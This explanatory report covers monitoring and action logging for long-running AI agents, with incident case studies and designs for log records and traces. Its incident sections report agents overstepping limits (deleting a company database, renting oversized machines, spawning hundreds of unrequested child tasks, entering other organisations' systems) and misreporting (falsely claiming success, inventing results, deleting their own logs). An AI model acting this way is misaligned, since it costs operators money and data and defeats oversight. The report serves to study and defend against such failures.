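# Monitoring and Action Logging for Long-Running AI Agents

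## What is a long-running agent, and why does it need watching?

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task by using tools, such as a web browser, command line, email account or payment card, and decides each next step itself. A chatbot gives its answer to a person, who decides what to do with it, whereas an agent acts directly. Many agents finish within minutes, but a long-running agent works for hours or days. For most of that time its operator, the person or organisation that runs it and is responsible for what it does, is asleep or busy with something else. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported in 2026 that dozens of Claude agents had worked for 11 days on a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem while a researcher gave only occasional high-level instructions.

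### How an agent works

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) divides an agent into four components: the model, the tools, the environment it runs in, and the harness, meaning the model's instructions and guardrails. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) uses "harness" more broadly, for all the software and configuration through which a model receives information, uses tools, resumes work and affects things outside itself. The broader sense suits monitoring better because it includes the place where an operator can record or refuse an action.

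*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from the standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message or a tool call, which is a single request to act, such as running a command or loading a page. If the model returns a tool call, the harness carries it out, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This may happen hundreds of times. The cycle ends when the model returns a final message, and no step in it checks whether that message is true.

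According to Bolin, Codex confines the commands that go through its own command-line tool, but tools from outside suppliers must enforce their own limits, so a harness does not necessarily control everything that passes through it. The prompt also grows with every step of a task. Because a model can take in only so much text at once, Codex replaces the history with a condensed version when the prompt gets too long. An instruction from Friday may therefore reach the model on Sunday only in condensed form. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's models got worse at remembering instructions over long runs until OpenAI trained them specifically to do better.

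An agent can also start other agents and give each a part of the work. A run is everything an agent does on one task from start to stop, including the work of the agents it starts. The transcript is the harness's record of the run's instructions, tool calls, results and, where available, reasoning. Anthropic points out that when several agents work in parallel, the user no longer has a single thread of actions to follow.

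Suppose a small manufacturer starts an agent on a Friday evening. The agent must collect current prices from 500 supplier websites and put them in a table by Monday morning. It has $200 to spend, and it may rent cloud machines to speed up the work and email suppliers that don't publish prices. Nobody plans to check on it before Monday.

### Unintended actions and their costs

An unintended action is one that the operator did not ask for and would not have approved. For example, the supplier agent might order a sample to see the delivery charge, or word an enquiry so that it reads as a commitment to buy. Such actions can happen even when the request and the website are legitimate. Attackers can also cause them by hiding instructions in a web page that the agent reads.

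Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, give a narrower definition: unsafe behaviour that departs from the user's intentions and arises from harmless instructions and surroundings. In their example, a user wants an account with restricted access, and the agent switches on password login for the whole machine. They trace such cases to the instruction itself, because no one can list every constraint on a task and the agent has to infer the rest. Their definition covers sequences of harmless-looking steps that together do damage, which is important for long runs. It leaves out plain slips, such as clicking "Delete" instead of "Save", because better models should make fewer of them. That exclusion makes sense for research on what agents aim at, but a slip can still destroy an operator's file, so slips belong in this report too. So do faults in the set-up,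 such as retry loops without a limit and mandates as broad as "resolve all complaints", which *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) lists among the ways a well-meaning operator causes harm.

The costs fall into four kinds, and a measure that limits one may do nothing about the others.

Money is the easiest resource to count. An agent spends it on purchases, rented machines and model usage, and *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories* (2025) warns that an unnoticed fault can quickly increase computing costs.

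An agent may destroy data without the loss appearing on any invoice. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 agent runs in software engineering, computer use and science. In one of them, the agent ran out of disk space and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of an experiment that had been running for weeks.

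Once information is released, deleting the original does not recall the copies. The harm depends on who saw the information and for how long. In March 2026, an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it, according to *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026).

Finally, the agent can harm third parties, who never agreed to the experiment. If thousands of automated requests slow down a supplier's website, the manufacturer's accounts won't show that harm. The $200 budget directly limits only the first kind of cost, and it limits the other three indirectly at best.

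### Why ordinary software monitoring falls short

Operators of ordinary software watch for crashes, error codes, slow responses and unusual load, which works because a conventional program usually produces an error when it fails. But an agent can fail even when every command it issues succeeds. For example, deleting the wrong directory returns the same result as deleting the right one.

The operator also cannot rely on the agent's own account. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared what agents told simulated customers with what the database showed, over 9,876 runs. Agents claimed success in 45% of failed airline runs and 47% of failed retail runs, or roughly one in ten of all airline and retail runs. In telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently, they did so in only 3% of failed runs. The difference suggests that false claims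 of success are much less common when a second party can check the facts, though Advani cautions that a single such setting cannot establish the cause.

A false report can also lead to further actions. In a case from *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), an agent told its user that a flight booking was complete without checking the page, and then created real calendar entries from the unconfirmed details.

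An agent can also complete its task and still do damage. The run that wiped out the experiment passed its test. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions in their audit. None were necessary for the task, and three quarters were irreversible. A simple search for suspicious text patterns missed 77% of these. An operator who looks only at the finished price table on Monday would learn little about what the agent did to produce it.

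A second difficulty is that a test run does not show what the real run will do. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, gave 15 models the same tasks five times each, with deliberate randomness switched off where possible. Agents that solved a task in one run often failed it in another. They tended to choose similar kinds of action but in varying order, and the amount of computing they used varied widely. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, measured the consistency of tool choice separately from that of the details passed to each tool. Over ten repetitions with older models, the sequence of tools had an average similarity of 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the details averaged 0.69. For vaguely worded requests, the similarity of the details dropped to 0.52.

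Yagubyan found no significant link between variation in the details and failure at the task. This is somewhat reassuring, but the experiment used simulated tools. In a real payment, the details are the amount and the recipient, so variation could send the wrong sum or pay the wrong person.

These problems get worse the longer an agent runs. In the runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, a step that followed a correct step was wrong 3.0% of the time in software engineering and 5.3% in computer use. After a wrong step, those rates were 40.4% and 58.1%. Part of the increase may be due to errors clustering in hard tasks. But even if every step had only a 3% chance of going wrong, only about one run in twenty would get through 100 steps without an error.

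Whether an early error matters depends heavily on the feedback the agent gets from its environment. The software agents usually overlooked their mistakes but still solved 72% of the tasks, because failing tests exposed the problem. The computer-use agents more often noticed that something was wrong, yet solved only 19%. Collecting prices looks more like the computer-use tasks. If the agent misreads one supplier's price per hundred as a price per item, no test fails, and it may repeat the mistake on every similar page. Of the failed software and computer-use runs, 84% ended on a step that looked correct.

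Persistence adds another risk. OpenAI found that a model trained for long tasks kept trying where earlier models had stopped and returned to the user, which gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. Some of its steps looked acceptable individually but together led to an outcome that no one would have approved.

### Which actions need the closest watch

No operator can study every step of an agent's weekend of work, and most steps are not worth studying. *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, a September 2025 report from Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and civil society groups, proposes three features for deciding where to look. Stakes are how serious the consequences would be if the agent failed. Reversibility is how easily someone can correct or undo an action. Affordances are what the agent's design enables it to do,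 which in practice means what it can reach with its tools. An agent that picks and combines tools freely and keeps a memory between sessions can do far more than one that follows a fixed workflow.

Where these features indicate danger, the report recommends real-time failure detection, in which automated systems monitor the agent's behaviour, flag anomalies, and either halt the agent or call in a person. The three features divide the agent's actions in the supplier run roughly as follows.

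| Action | Stakes | Reversibility | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a public price page | Low | Nothing to undo | Narrow |
| Rent a cloud machine | Low at first, rising by the hour | The machine can go; the money stays spent | Wide: it can run other programs |
| Email a supplier | High if the text reads as an order | None once sent | Wide if any address is allowed |
| Overwrite the company's price file | High without a backup | Full with a backup | Depends on which folders the agent can open |

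The table also shows a weakness in rating each action separately. A single needless email matters little, so this method could miss the harm of sending 500 to the firm's entire supply base. Partnership on AI partly addresses this by asking for checks before actions, during execution and across steps, but an operator still has to decide how to weigh the combined stakes of many small actions.

Restricting what an agent can do prevents some failures. For example, an agent without a payment card cannot overspend. Srikumar and Nguyen accept the value of such restrictions but argue that monitoring is still needed, because restrictions work only against failures that someone has predicted. They recommend matching the level of monitoring to the risk, so that an agent that checks loan applications gets more scrutiny than one that summarises meeting notes.

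Better models only partly reduce the need for monitoring. Rabanser and colleagues found markedly fewer rule violations in the newest models, but Anthropic's engineers describe risk as depending on both how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. They report that safeguards and training have steadily made failures less likely, while the potential damage grows each time an agent is given more access.

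### How to measure a check

Any check on an agent, whether a fixed rule, another model or a person, has two error rates. The miss rate is the share of harmful actions it lets through, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless actions it flags or blocks. Judging a check takes both rates, because it could get a miss rate of zero by blocking everything or a false alarm rate of zero by never flagging or blocking anything.

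Say the supplier agent makes 4,000 tool calls over the weekend, of which 10 are harmful. A check flags 8 of the 10, so its miss rate is 20%. It also flags 40 of the 3,990 harmless calls, a false alarm rate of about 1%. The operator receives 48 alerts, and only one in six concerns a real problem. Harmful actions may well be rarer than this. The 65 unsafe actions that Rahman and colleagues found amount to roughly one in 1,200 steps. At that rate, the same check would produce about 15 false alerts for every true one. A stricter setting usually catches more harmful calls but also interrupts the operator more often. Partnership on AI warns that badly calibrated monitoring can overwhelm the people who receive the alerts, or miss critical failures.

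The third measure is detection delay, the time from an unintended action until someone who can stop it learns of it. An unread alert does not end the delay. If the agent rents an unnecessary machine at $4 an hour at 11 p.m. on Friday and the operator reads the alert at 8 a.m. on Saturday, the delay is nine hours and the cost is $36. If the operator doesn't read it until 9 a.m. on Monday, the delay is 58 hours and, with no spending limit, the cost is $232, which is more than the budget for the whole task.

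## What has gone wrong when agents ran unwatched?

In the supplier example, leaving an alert unread until Monday morning cost $232. Some real operators lost far more in 2026, including one that lost about $50,000 in under an hour. Four cases from that year show three ways agents do damage. In slow spending, an agent repeats an action that costs little each time, and the bill grows until someone stops it. In fast destruction, a single action does the harm before anyone can react. In growth beyond the task, an agent keeps adding work that nobody asked for. Some cases fit more than one description, and the evidence ranges from a card charge to an estimate of unknown origin.

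### Slow spending

A global financial-services company assigned an agent to reconcile anomalies in its accounting ledger and let it read and change its billing databases. The agent found a corrupted null value (a damaged marker for missing data), and the tool it used to format the record failed. It then tried repeatedly to correct the record. In under an hour, it made more than 15,000 calls to paid services, ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges, and disrupted live business transactions.

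The case comes from *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Mandiant, Google's security consultancy. Pogorelec (2026) put it in the headline of *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*, and Churchill (2026) retold it in detail in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*. Both articles are based on a single description of an anonymous company. Churchill does not say who stopped the agent, or how.

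On average, the agent made more than four calls a second and spent over $800 a minute. Each call cost only about $3.30, so a limit on repeated attempts would have saved nearly all the money. Churchill imagines a limit that stops the agent at its 200th call, which would have held the loss to about $670 at the average price. Churchill also argues that the agent needed only to read the ledger and propose corrections. With that narrower access, the loop would still have wasted money but could not have touched live transactions. A security test that looks for break-ins would not have revealed the fault, because nobody had attacked the agent.

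The second case took about a day, and much of it happened in public. DN42 is a hobby network whose members practise running the technology behind the internet's main connections. On 9 May 2026, an agent posted a request for help on the site where DN42 keeps its registry. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) reproduces the request. The agent wrote that its user, JertLinc, wanted it to join the network and create an index of it, and that it had until the following week, when its key for the cloud provider Amazon Web Services (AWS) would expire. It added that its instructions barred it from writing code in repositories. JertLinc had apparently restricted the agent where a mistake would have done little harm, while giving it full access to AWS.

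According to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026), the agent chose five machines with 48 virtual processors each, plus supporting services. DN42 members estimated that a $5-a-month server could have done the job. The agent then applied the same set-up file repeatedly, renting duplicates each time. JertLinc noticed a day later, when the card showed a $6,531.30 charge. AWS eventually reduced the bill to $1,894.

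AWS logs the launch of a machine within minutes, but its cost figures can lag by up to 24 hours, so a spending alert can arrive after the money is spent. The bill grew by about $270 an hour on average, so an alert on the first launch, read within 15 minutes, might have kept the loss below $100.

The agent had also described its oversized plan in a proposal that any DN42 member could read. Members were discussing the agent in their chat channel on the morning it appeared, and one remarked that such agents still need a person supervising them. They anticipated trouble before the operator did but could not switch the agent off. Some fed it misleading information and text designed to waste its effort, which may have added to the bill.

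Cross (2026), in *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network*, attributes most of the cost to the repeated set-ups, which the agent started after errors. Cross credits this explanation to the operator but mistakes Lan Tian, who only documented the affair, for the operator, so the explanation may be an observer's reconstruction. In chat messages that Lan Tian published, JertLinc concluded that the next attempt needed a better agent. Cross disagrees, arguing that a more capable agent with the same unlimited access is a bigger risk. A better model might well have picked a smaller machine, but it would still have had no spending limit, and JertLinc would still have learned of any mistake from the card.

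An agent can slowly run up spending without any error. *Why Codex burns a weekly limit in a day*, by the software firm Relux Works, examined an archive of 3,808 Codex sessions. In 52 of them (1.4%), Codex ran in a mode that keeps it working towards a goal. These sessions used half of all input tokens, the fragments of text by which providers meter model use. The mode restarts the model 0.03 seconds after each turn. When the agent has to wait for something, it checks again and again, and each check makes the model reread hundreds of thousands of tokens. An operator who looked at the actions would see only that the agent was waiting, not how many tokens it was using.

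### Fast destruction

PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car-rental firms, lost its customer database in nine seconds. The company was using Cursor, a coding agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Mallett (2026) reported at the end of April, in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, that the agent was doing a routine task when it ran into a credential mismatch and deleted the storage volume that held the database. For 30 hours, car-rental firms could not reach their customer records and bookings. PocketOS recovered its data two days later.

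The founder, Jer Crane, published the agent's explanation, in which the agent acknowledged that nobody had asked it to delete anything and that it had acted on its own to fix the mismatch. It also listed the safety rules it had broken, including a ban on destructive or irreversible actions without permission. The explanation is weak evidence of why the agent acted, though several headlines treated it as a confession. The agent wrote it afterwards in reply to a question, and a model can produce a convincing reason whether or not that reason played any part. The deletion itself is better evidence that nothing outside the model enforced the ban, which was only an instruction to the model.

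In the quoted statements, Crane doesn't say which credential the agent used or why it had permission to delete a live database. The statements about backups are also hard to reconcile. Crane said that the last three months of reservations were gone, which suggests that the newest backup the company could reach at the time was about three months old. But the company got its data back within days, so either a newer copy existed elsewhere or someone restored the volume. PocketOS needed narrower permissions if the credential was too powerful, and it also needed a backup it could restore itself if the only recent one was out of reach.

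In either case, nobody could have stepped in during those nine seconds. Even an instant alert would have reached Crane after the deletion, so it could only have helped the repair start sooner.

Other destructive failures look more like slips. In July 2026 Thibault Sottiaux, who leads Codex at OpenAI, responded to a handful of reports that the GPT-5.6 model had deleted users' files. He said that the model had typically been trying to set up a temporary folder and had deleted the user's home folder by mistake (statement republished in Willison, 2026). This happened most often when users had given Codex full access without a sandbox (a confined area of the machine) or automatic review of its actions. This is OpenAI's own account, and it attributes part of the cause to users' settings, but it identifies conditions that an operator can check before a run.

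In *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*, posted on the public issue tracker for Codex, the user lasertiger reported that a GPT-6 model asked to restart a server damaged the software that starts and manages the machine's services. The user estimated the loss at more than $10,000. Even a short task with a narrow request can lead to a large loss.

### Growth beyond the task

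One fairly small, well-documented case shows how an agent can keep working past a usage limit. In the forum post *My codex session hit its subscription limit*, a user described dividing a large image and video analysis job among ten Codex sessions. On 19 July 2026, one session used up the user's subscription allowance and carried on through a separate service that charges per use. The billing export showed 1,917 requests and 62.2 million tokens in one day, at a cost of about $453, and three automatic top-ups from the user's card. The July bill came to $812.47, although the user had set a $600 spending limit.

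*OpenAI Agent Spends $78,000 Unsupervised, Deletes Logs* (Cross, 2026) describes a far larger case with much poorer records. On 10 July 2026, a user asked Codex to check the user interface of one part of a product. Codex started 826 child tasks and switched to a more capable model without asking the user to confirm either step. The work spread to server infrastructure, login systems, audits and release preparation. The user had no spending limits or bank alerts. Cross reports that the estimated cost was $78,000 and that the agent deleted most of its own logs.

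Cross does not say who made that estimate, and cites no invoice. The token counts in the article are also hard to convert into money. Counters on the user's computer recorded about 147.9 billion tokens for a single group of 104 child tasks. At the average price in the $453 case, those tokens alone would have cost more than $1 million, about 14 times the estimate for the whole run. The comparison is rough because the models and the work differed, but it suggests that the counters mostly recorded text that Codex had re-sent to the model, for which providers usually charge much less.

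Very large token counts do occur when agents start other agents. The software blogger rulestack, in *One turn of our Claude Code agent used 3.57 billion tokens*, traced that total to one prompt and a 23-hour run, with child agents using most of the tokens. Even so, the single group of tasks in Cross's article would have used about 41 times as many.

The counters themselves may have been wrong. According to Huxiu's *Codex额度异常消耗致48小时内两次重置，OpenAI修复并发放重置卡* (2026), a Chinese report on a wave of complaints in June, OpenAI announced on 30 June that several faults had combined to drain users' allowances. Codex had reviewed code too often, split tasks into unnecessary subtasks and recorded some usage incorrectly. OpenAI reversed the changes responsible. The 826 tasks came ten days later, so a leftover fault could explain some of the extra work, some of the count or both. On 29 July another user's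 session made about 25,000 calls without producing any results. In the forum post *GPT-5.6*, the user suspected that the Codex program had got stuck in a loop of restarts. No published evidence connects either problem to the 826 tasks.

A setting could also be responsible. Vaughan (2026), in *Rollout Token Budgets and Multi-Agent Delegation*, describes a Codex mode that tells the model it can start child agents without the user asking. The mode is off by default, and Vaughan warns against using it without a token limit. If the user had turned it on, the child tasks were not strictly unauthorised, though few users would expect an interface check to start 826 of them.

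Because the logs were deleted, it is impossible to tell which of these explanations is right. About 2,550 older threads survived on the user's computer, but they hold only metadata, not the individual steps. Cross thinks a test version of the Codex software failed to keep the agent within its task, which may be right but can't be confirmed without the deleted logs.

### The four cases compared

| | Accounting agent | DN42 | Codex | PocketOS |
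|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main type | Slow spending | Slow spending | Growth beyond the task | Fast destruction |
| Instruction | Reconcile anomalies in a ledger | Join the network and index it by the following week | Check the interface of one part of a product | A routine task |
| First wrong action | Kept retrying after a tool failed | Rented five oversized machines | Started child tasks outside the request | Deleted the database volume |
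| Signal at that moment | The tool's error, then thousands of similar calls | The launch records and the agent's public proposal | The number of child tasks and the change of model | The credential mismatch, then the deletion request |
| Who noticed, and when | Unknown; after about $50,000 of charges | The operator, a day later, from the card charge | Unknown; the case became public 11 weeks later | Unknown; the outage fell on a weekend |
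| Final cost | About $50,000 and disrupted transactions | $6,531.30, later reduced to $1,894 | An estimated $78,000; estimator unknown | A 30-hour outage; data back after two days |
| Missing control | A limit on retries and spending; read-only access | A block on large machines; an alert on each launch | A limit on child tasks and tokens; logs out of the agent's reach | Approval enforced outside the model; probably a recent separate backup |

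Only the DN42 accounts record who noticed the problem and roughly when. For the other three cases, nobody outside the companies can work out how long the problem went undetected. Future incident reports could easily include this delay.

The early signals in the table concern actions, such as a launch, a failed tool or a new child task. Cost showed up later, by a whole day in the DN42 case. Cost is also ambiguous. Cross reports that the top tenth of OpenAI's researchers were spending more than $7,000 a day on tokens in August 2026, which is more than the entire DN42 bill. An alert at $5,000 a day would not have helped JertLinc, and it would have gone off constantly for those researchers. A sensible level depends on what the particular task should cost.

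Actions are easier to interpret in hindsight than at the time. Tool failures and extra child tasks are routine in a long run, and an operator alerted to each one would soon stop reading the alerts. Cross cites a warning from the security company Forcepoint that one ordinary-looking request can set off hundreds of operations, each too small to trigger a limit. Repetition is a better sign of trouble, because the thousandth retry on the same ledger entry, or the second identical set of five large machines, is hard to explain as normal work.

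The controls in the bottom row are hypotheses. Tobias Schmidt, an AWS consultant quoted by InfoQ, argues that existing AWS settings would have prevented the DN42 bill. His argument is convincing for the oversized machines, because a rule against renting them would have blocked the first request. It is less certain for the total bill, because an agent limited to small machines can still rent many of them.

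### What the cases cannot show

People publish failures that are expensive, strange or funny. Lan Tian, for example, filed the DN42 post under "Fun". Companies have little reason to announce that they lost $400 to a retry loop, and good reason to keep quiet about losing a customer's data. Failures that nobody has noticed go unreported. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) covers three incidents, disclosed by Anthropic that July, in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission, including one that had gone undetected for months.

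Most of the accounts also come from only one of the parties involved. Crane was answerable to customers, and OpenAI has an interest in defending its product. Retellings add further errors. Besides Cross's confusion over the DN42 operator, Mallett calls Cursor an Anthropic product, when Anthropic supplied only the model. Such errors make it harder to tell whether the model, the harness or the operator's set-up was at fault.

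Systematic counts avoid some of these problems. The best known comes from METR, a non-profit that tests whether AI systems could pose catastrophic risks. Its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for example by leaving a test environment, gaining extra permissions, inventing results or hiding what they had done. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and extensive unpublished information.

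This method finds incidents that companies would not normally publicise, but it covers only four developers and depends partly on what they recorded and shared. The definition also leaves out many failures. The accounting agent's loop would probably not qualify, since the agent was still trying to do its job, and neither would the accidental deletion of a home folder. The figure of 44 is therefore not a count of the failures that concern an operator worried about bills and lost files.

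An earlier article by Vaughan (2026) discusses another count, a catalogue of 63 incidents from 2023 to 2026 in which agents overran their budgets. Every entry needed a documented loss in dollars, a statement from a user or maintainer, and a quoted report from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults. These requirements make the entries more credible than a typical news story, but they also exclude losses that nobody reported publicly or could express in dollars, which would rule out most destroyed data. The catalogue sorts the incidents into eight groups. One consists of endless retries, as in the accounting case. In another, an agent starts several child agents that can each spend the parent's full budget, so three children can spend three times the intended amount.

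Broader databases have looser standards. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an AI incident monitor. One entry, *AI Agent 'OpenClaw' Causes Academic Fraud and Financial Loss* (2026), has an AI-written summary and covers both academic papers with invented references and unexpected bills from an agent that ran continuously, although these harms affected different people. The number of entries can therefore differ from the number of events. Unexpected bills are also an unreliable measure of agent failures, since they can result from theft. InfoQ discusses the DN42 case alongside a $14,000 bill that attackers ran up with a small agency's stolen keys.

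None of these counts gives a failure rate, because none includes the runs in which nothing went wrong. METR's 44 incidents would be a rate of 0.44% if they came from 10,000 runs, but only 0.00044% if they came from 10 million. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, comes closer to a rate. According to Cross, it reported in April 2026 that most enterprises running agents had experienced at least one agent-related incident in the previous year. But that is a rate per company, so a firm with one agent counts the same as a firm with thousands. Relux Works had a proper total, 3,808 sessions, but it measured token use in one archive, not harm.

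Tests such as the audit by Rahman and colleagues provide a failure rate for test tasks, not for live businesses. METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and to let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. To calculate a failure rate, companies would also have to count their uneventful runs and use the same definition of an incident for every run.

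## What should be recorded about each action?

An action log is a structured record of what an agent did, when, under whose authority and with what effect. The surviving records of the $78,000 Codex run do not contain its individual steps. A good action log, stored where the agent could not delete it, would have preserved them. A person or program reading the log while the agent is still running could also notice five unneeded machines on the night the agent rents them.

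### The fields of an action record

The transcript of a run contains most of what happened, but it is unstructured text that can fill thousands of pages. An action log splits every tool call into named fields, so a program can search for, say, every rented machine that is still running.

The run identifier links an action to a task. When an agent starts a child agent, the child's work gets its own run identifier, and a parent-run field records the identifier of the run that started it. Without the parent-run field, the 826 child tasks in the Codex case would look like 826 separate jobs.

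For each action, the harness should record both the model it requested and the model that answered, because the two can differ. It should also record the version of the standing instructions and whether it had already condensed the history. If the agent breaks a rule, the operator will want to know whether that rule was still in the prompt.

The instruction field helps explain why the agent acted. The harness can copy the operator's instruction word for word, but it usually has to rely on the agent to identify which instruction an action serves. The agent may be wrong, so the log should keep the operator's words and the agent's stated purpose in separate fields.

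The credential field shows whose authority the agent used. It should hold the name of the key or account and its permissions, but never the secret key itself. Operators can then spot a credential that permits more than the task needs.

The log should record the tool name and its exact arguments, which show what the agent asked for. Tool names alone are not enough, because Yagubyan found that the arguments varied more than the choice of tool.

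The result is what the tool returned, and the resource field identifies what changed. An operator needs both, because a report of success does not show which resource the agent changed. For a file, the resource field could hold its location, size and last backup date. For a cloud machine, it should hold the identifier needed to switch the machine off.

The cost field shows whether the run is within its budget. It should include both past spending and the hourly cost of anything still running, since those charges will keep adding up. AWS's cost figures can lag by a day, so the harness has to estimate costs from a price list.

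The approval field records the person or rule that allowed the action, the time of approval, and the exact request the person saw. If the action needed no approval, the harness should record that, since an empty field could also mean that the agent bypassed the check.

The last field shows whether anyone can undo the action, and how. The operator should set this in advance for each tool, because an agent that misjudges an action may also misjudge how easy it is to reverse.

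The harness should write each record in two steps, one before it runs the call and one after. If it logged only completed calls, the log would omit a command that crashed the machine partway through.

### How a trace connects actions

Monitoring software works with logs, metrics and traces. A log is a series of time-stamped records of individual events. A metric is a number that changes over time, such as dollars spent per hour. A trace joins the events of one run into a tree, so an operator can follow any action back to whatever started it.

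Each operation in the tree is a span with a start time, an end time and an identifier. The harness creates a trace identifier at the start of the run, and every span records it along with the identifier of its parent span. When an agent starts a child agent, the harness has to pass both identifiers to the child. Otherwise, the child's work appears as a new trace with no parent.

Suppose the supplier-price agent starts a child agent to load web pages, and the child rents some machines. The rental span's parent is the child agent's span. That span's parent is the span in which the price agent started the child, and the parent of that one is the operator's original request.

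Honeycomb, which sells monitoring software, gives two rules for keeping such a chain readable. The first is that each agent should have its own name instead of inheriting its parent's. An agent without a name appears as "Unknown" in Honeycomb's display. The second is that the agent that makes the call should produce the span for the hand-over.

CNCF, a foundation that hosts open-source software for cloud computing, published advice from a team that had run agents in production for months. The team bases alerts on metrics because traces contain too much detail to alert on. It uses traces to find the cause of a fault, since metrics contain too little detail to explain it. In the supplier run, a metric would show the number of rented machines jumping from zero to five, and the trace would show which agent had rented them. The team also records every tool call in an append-only log, where software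 can add entries but can't change old ones. The advice is sensible, but it is based on experience, and the team gives no measurements.

### One record in full

At 11 p.m. on Friday, the child agent decides to load supplier pages in parallel. It rents five large machines at $4 an hour each, though one small machine at $0.10 an hour would be enough. A full record of the rental call might look like this:

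| Field | Recorded value | How it looks |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Friday, requested 23:00:04, finished 23:00:09 | Normal |
| Run and parent run | page-loader-1, started by supplier-prices | Normal |
| Trace, span and parent span | T-88, S-412, S-398 | Normal |
| Model | Same model requested and used | Normal |
| Prompt | Version 3, history condensed once | Normal |
| Operator's instruction | "You may rent cloud machines to speed up the work." | Normal |
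| Agent's stated purpose | Load supplier pages in parallel | Normal |
| Credential | Cloud account "price-agent"; may rent any size and number | Too broad |
| Tool | rent_machines | Normal |
| Arguments | Size: 48 processors. Number: 5. End time: none | Reveals the error |
| Result | Success | Normal |
| Resources changed | Created machines M-1 to M-5 | Reveals the number, but not the size |
| Spent so far | $6.40 of $200 | Normal |
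| Hourly cost of running machines | $20.00, previously $0 | Reveals the error |
| Approval | Not required; the operator's rule allows rentals | Normal |
| Reversible? | Can switch machines off; cannot recover money spent | Normal for a rental |

Most of the record would look the same if the agent had rented the right machine. The tool succeeded, the instruction allowed it, and the run had used only 3% of its budget. The arguments and the hourly cost show the error. At $20 an hour, the remaining $193.60 would run out in less than ten hours, before 9 a.m. on Saturday. If nobody noticed until 9 a.m. on Monday and nothing enforced the budget, the machines would cost $1,160, compared with $5.80 for the small machine.

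Even from the arguments, a reader can spot the error only if they know what the task needs. Five machines with 48 processors each could be reasonable for simulating a car crash. If the operator writes down the expected resources before the run, in this case one small machine for two days, a program could compare them with the arguments and flag the difference without having to understand the task.

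### What researchers' tools capture

AgentTrace, a Python logging package from the University of California, Berkeley, records many of these fields automatically (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, *AgentTrace*, February 2026). It wraps the agent's functions so that each call produces one event when it starts and another when it ends or fails.

The tool sorts events into three groups. Operational events cover the agent's function calls, including how long they took and whether they worked. Cognitive events cover prompts, the model's answers and any reasoning that the model exposes in a recognisable format. Contextual events cover contact with outside systems, such as web requests and database queries. Every event has a timestamp, an identifier, a trace identifier and a span identifier, so an operator can see which reasoning came before which database query.

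AgentTrace's design limits its value as an action log. It stores summaries of a function's arguments and result, and the paper mentions details such as the number of arguments and the type of result. A summary with only those details would be the same for a call requesting one small machine as for a call requesting five large ones. The listed fields also don't cover credentials, approvals or reversibility, although an operator could add these because the package allows manual logging.

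AlSayyad and colleagues report no experiments. They say the tool adds little overhead because it produces two events per successful call and sends data in batches, but they give no timings. They also do not count how many actions the tool misses. It probably misses the actions of any separate program that the agent starts from the command line, because wrapping functions inside one Python process does not capture what another process does.

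*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, November 2026) surveys 90 studies and covers AgentTrace among other tools. It finds that existing tools record inputs, outputs, timing and the individual steps of a single agent well, but record the agent's reasoning, its permissions and the links between agents much less consistently. It gives only three examples of tools that record permissions and two that record reasoning.

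Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to how easy the information is to get. A harness already has the text of a tool call and can time it. Permissions often sit in a different system, so someone has to attach them to the action. If nobody does, anyone analyzing the log later has to guess. One method in the survey reconstructs an agent's likely reasoning from its inputs and outputs, which may help an investigator but is not evidence of what the model wrote.

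Most of the tools collect data from inside the agent's software, where they can record which agent acted and on what task. A smaller group monitors a boundary, such as the gateway between an agent and its tools. They can detect activity that the agent's software does not report, but often can't identify the agent or task responsible. Wang and colleagues found few tools that combine the two approaches. An operator who wants both kinds of data usually has to match the records by time and identifier, which is another reason to pass the trace identifier along with every call.

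The survey also shows that much of this research serves investigation after the fact. Four of the nine studies on detecting abnormal behaviour could produce their main result while the agent was still running, but none of the 16 studies on diagnosing failures could. The survey excluded industrial documentation, so it does not show what companies record in practice.

### The state of OpenTelemetry's conventions

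If every supplier uses its own field names, an operator with agents from three suppliers has to write three versions of each log search. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, tries to prevent this by defining a common format for logs, traces and metrics. Its conventions for generative AI specify what to call each field and when to fill it in.

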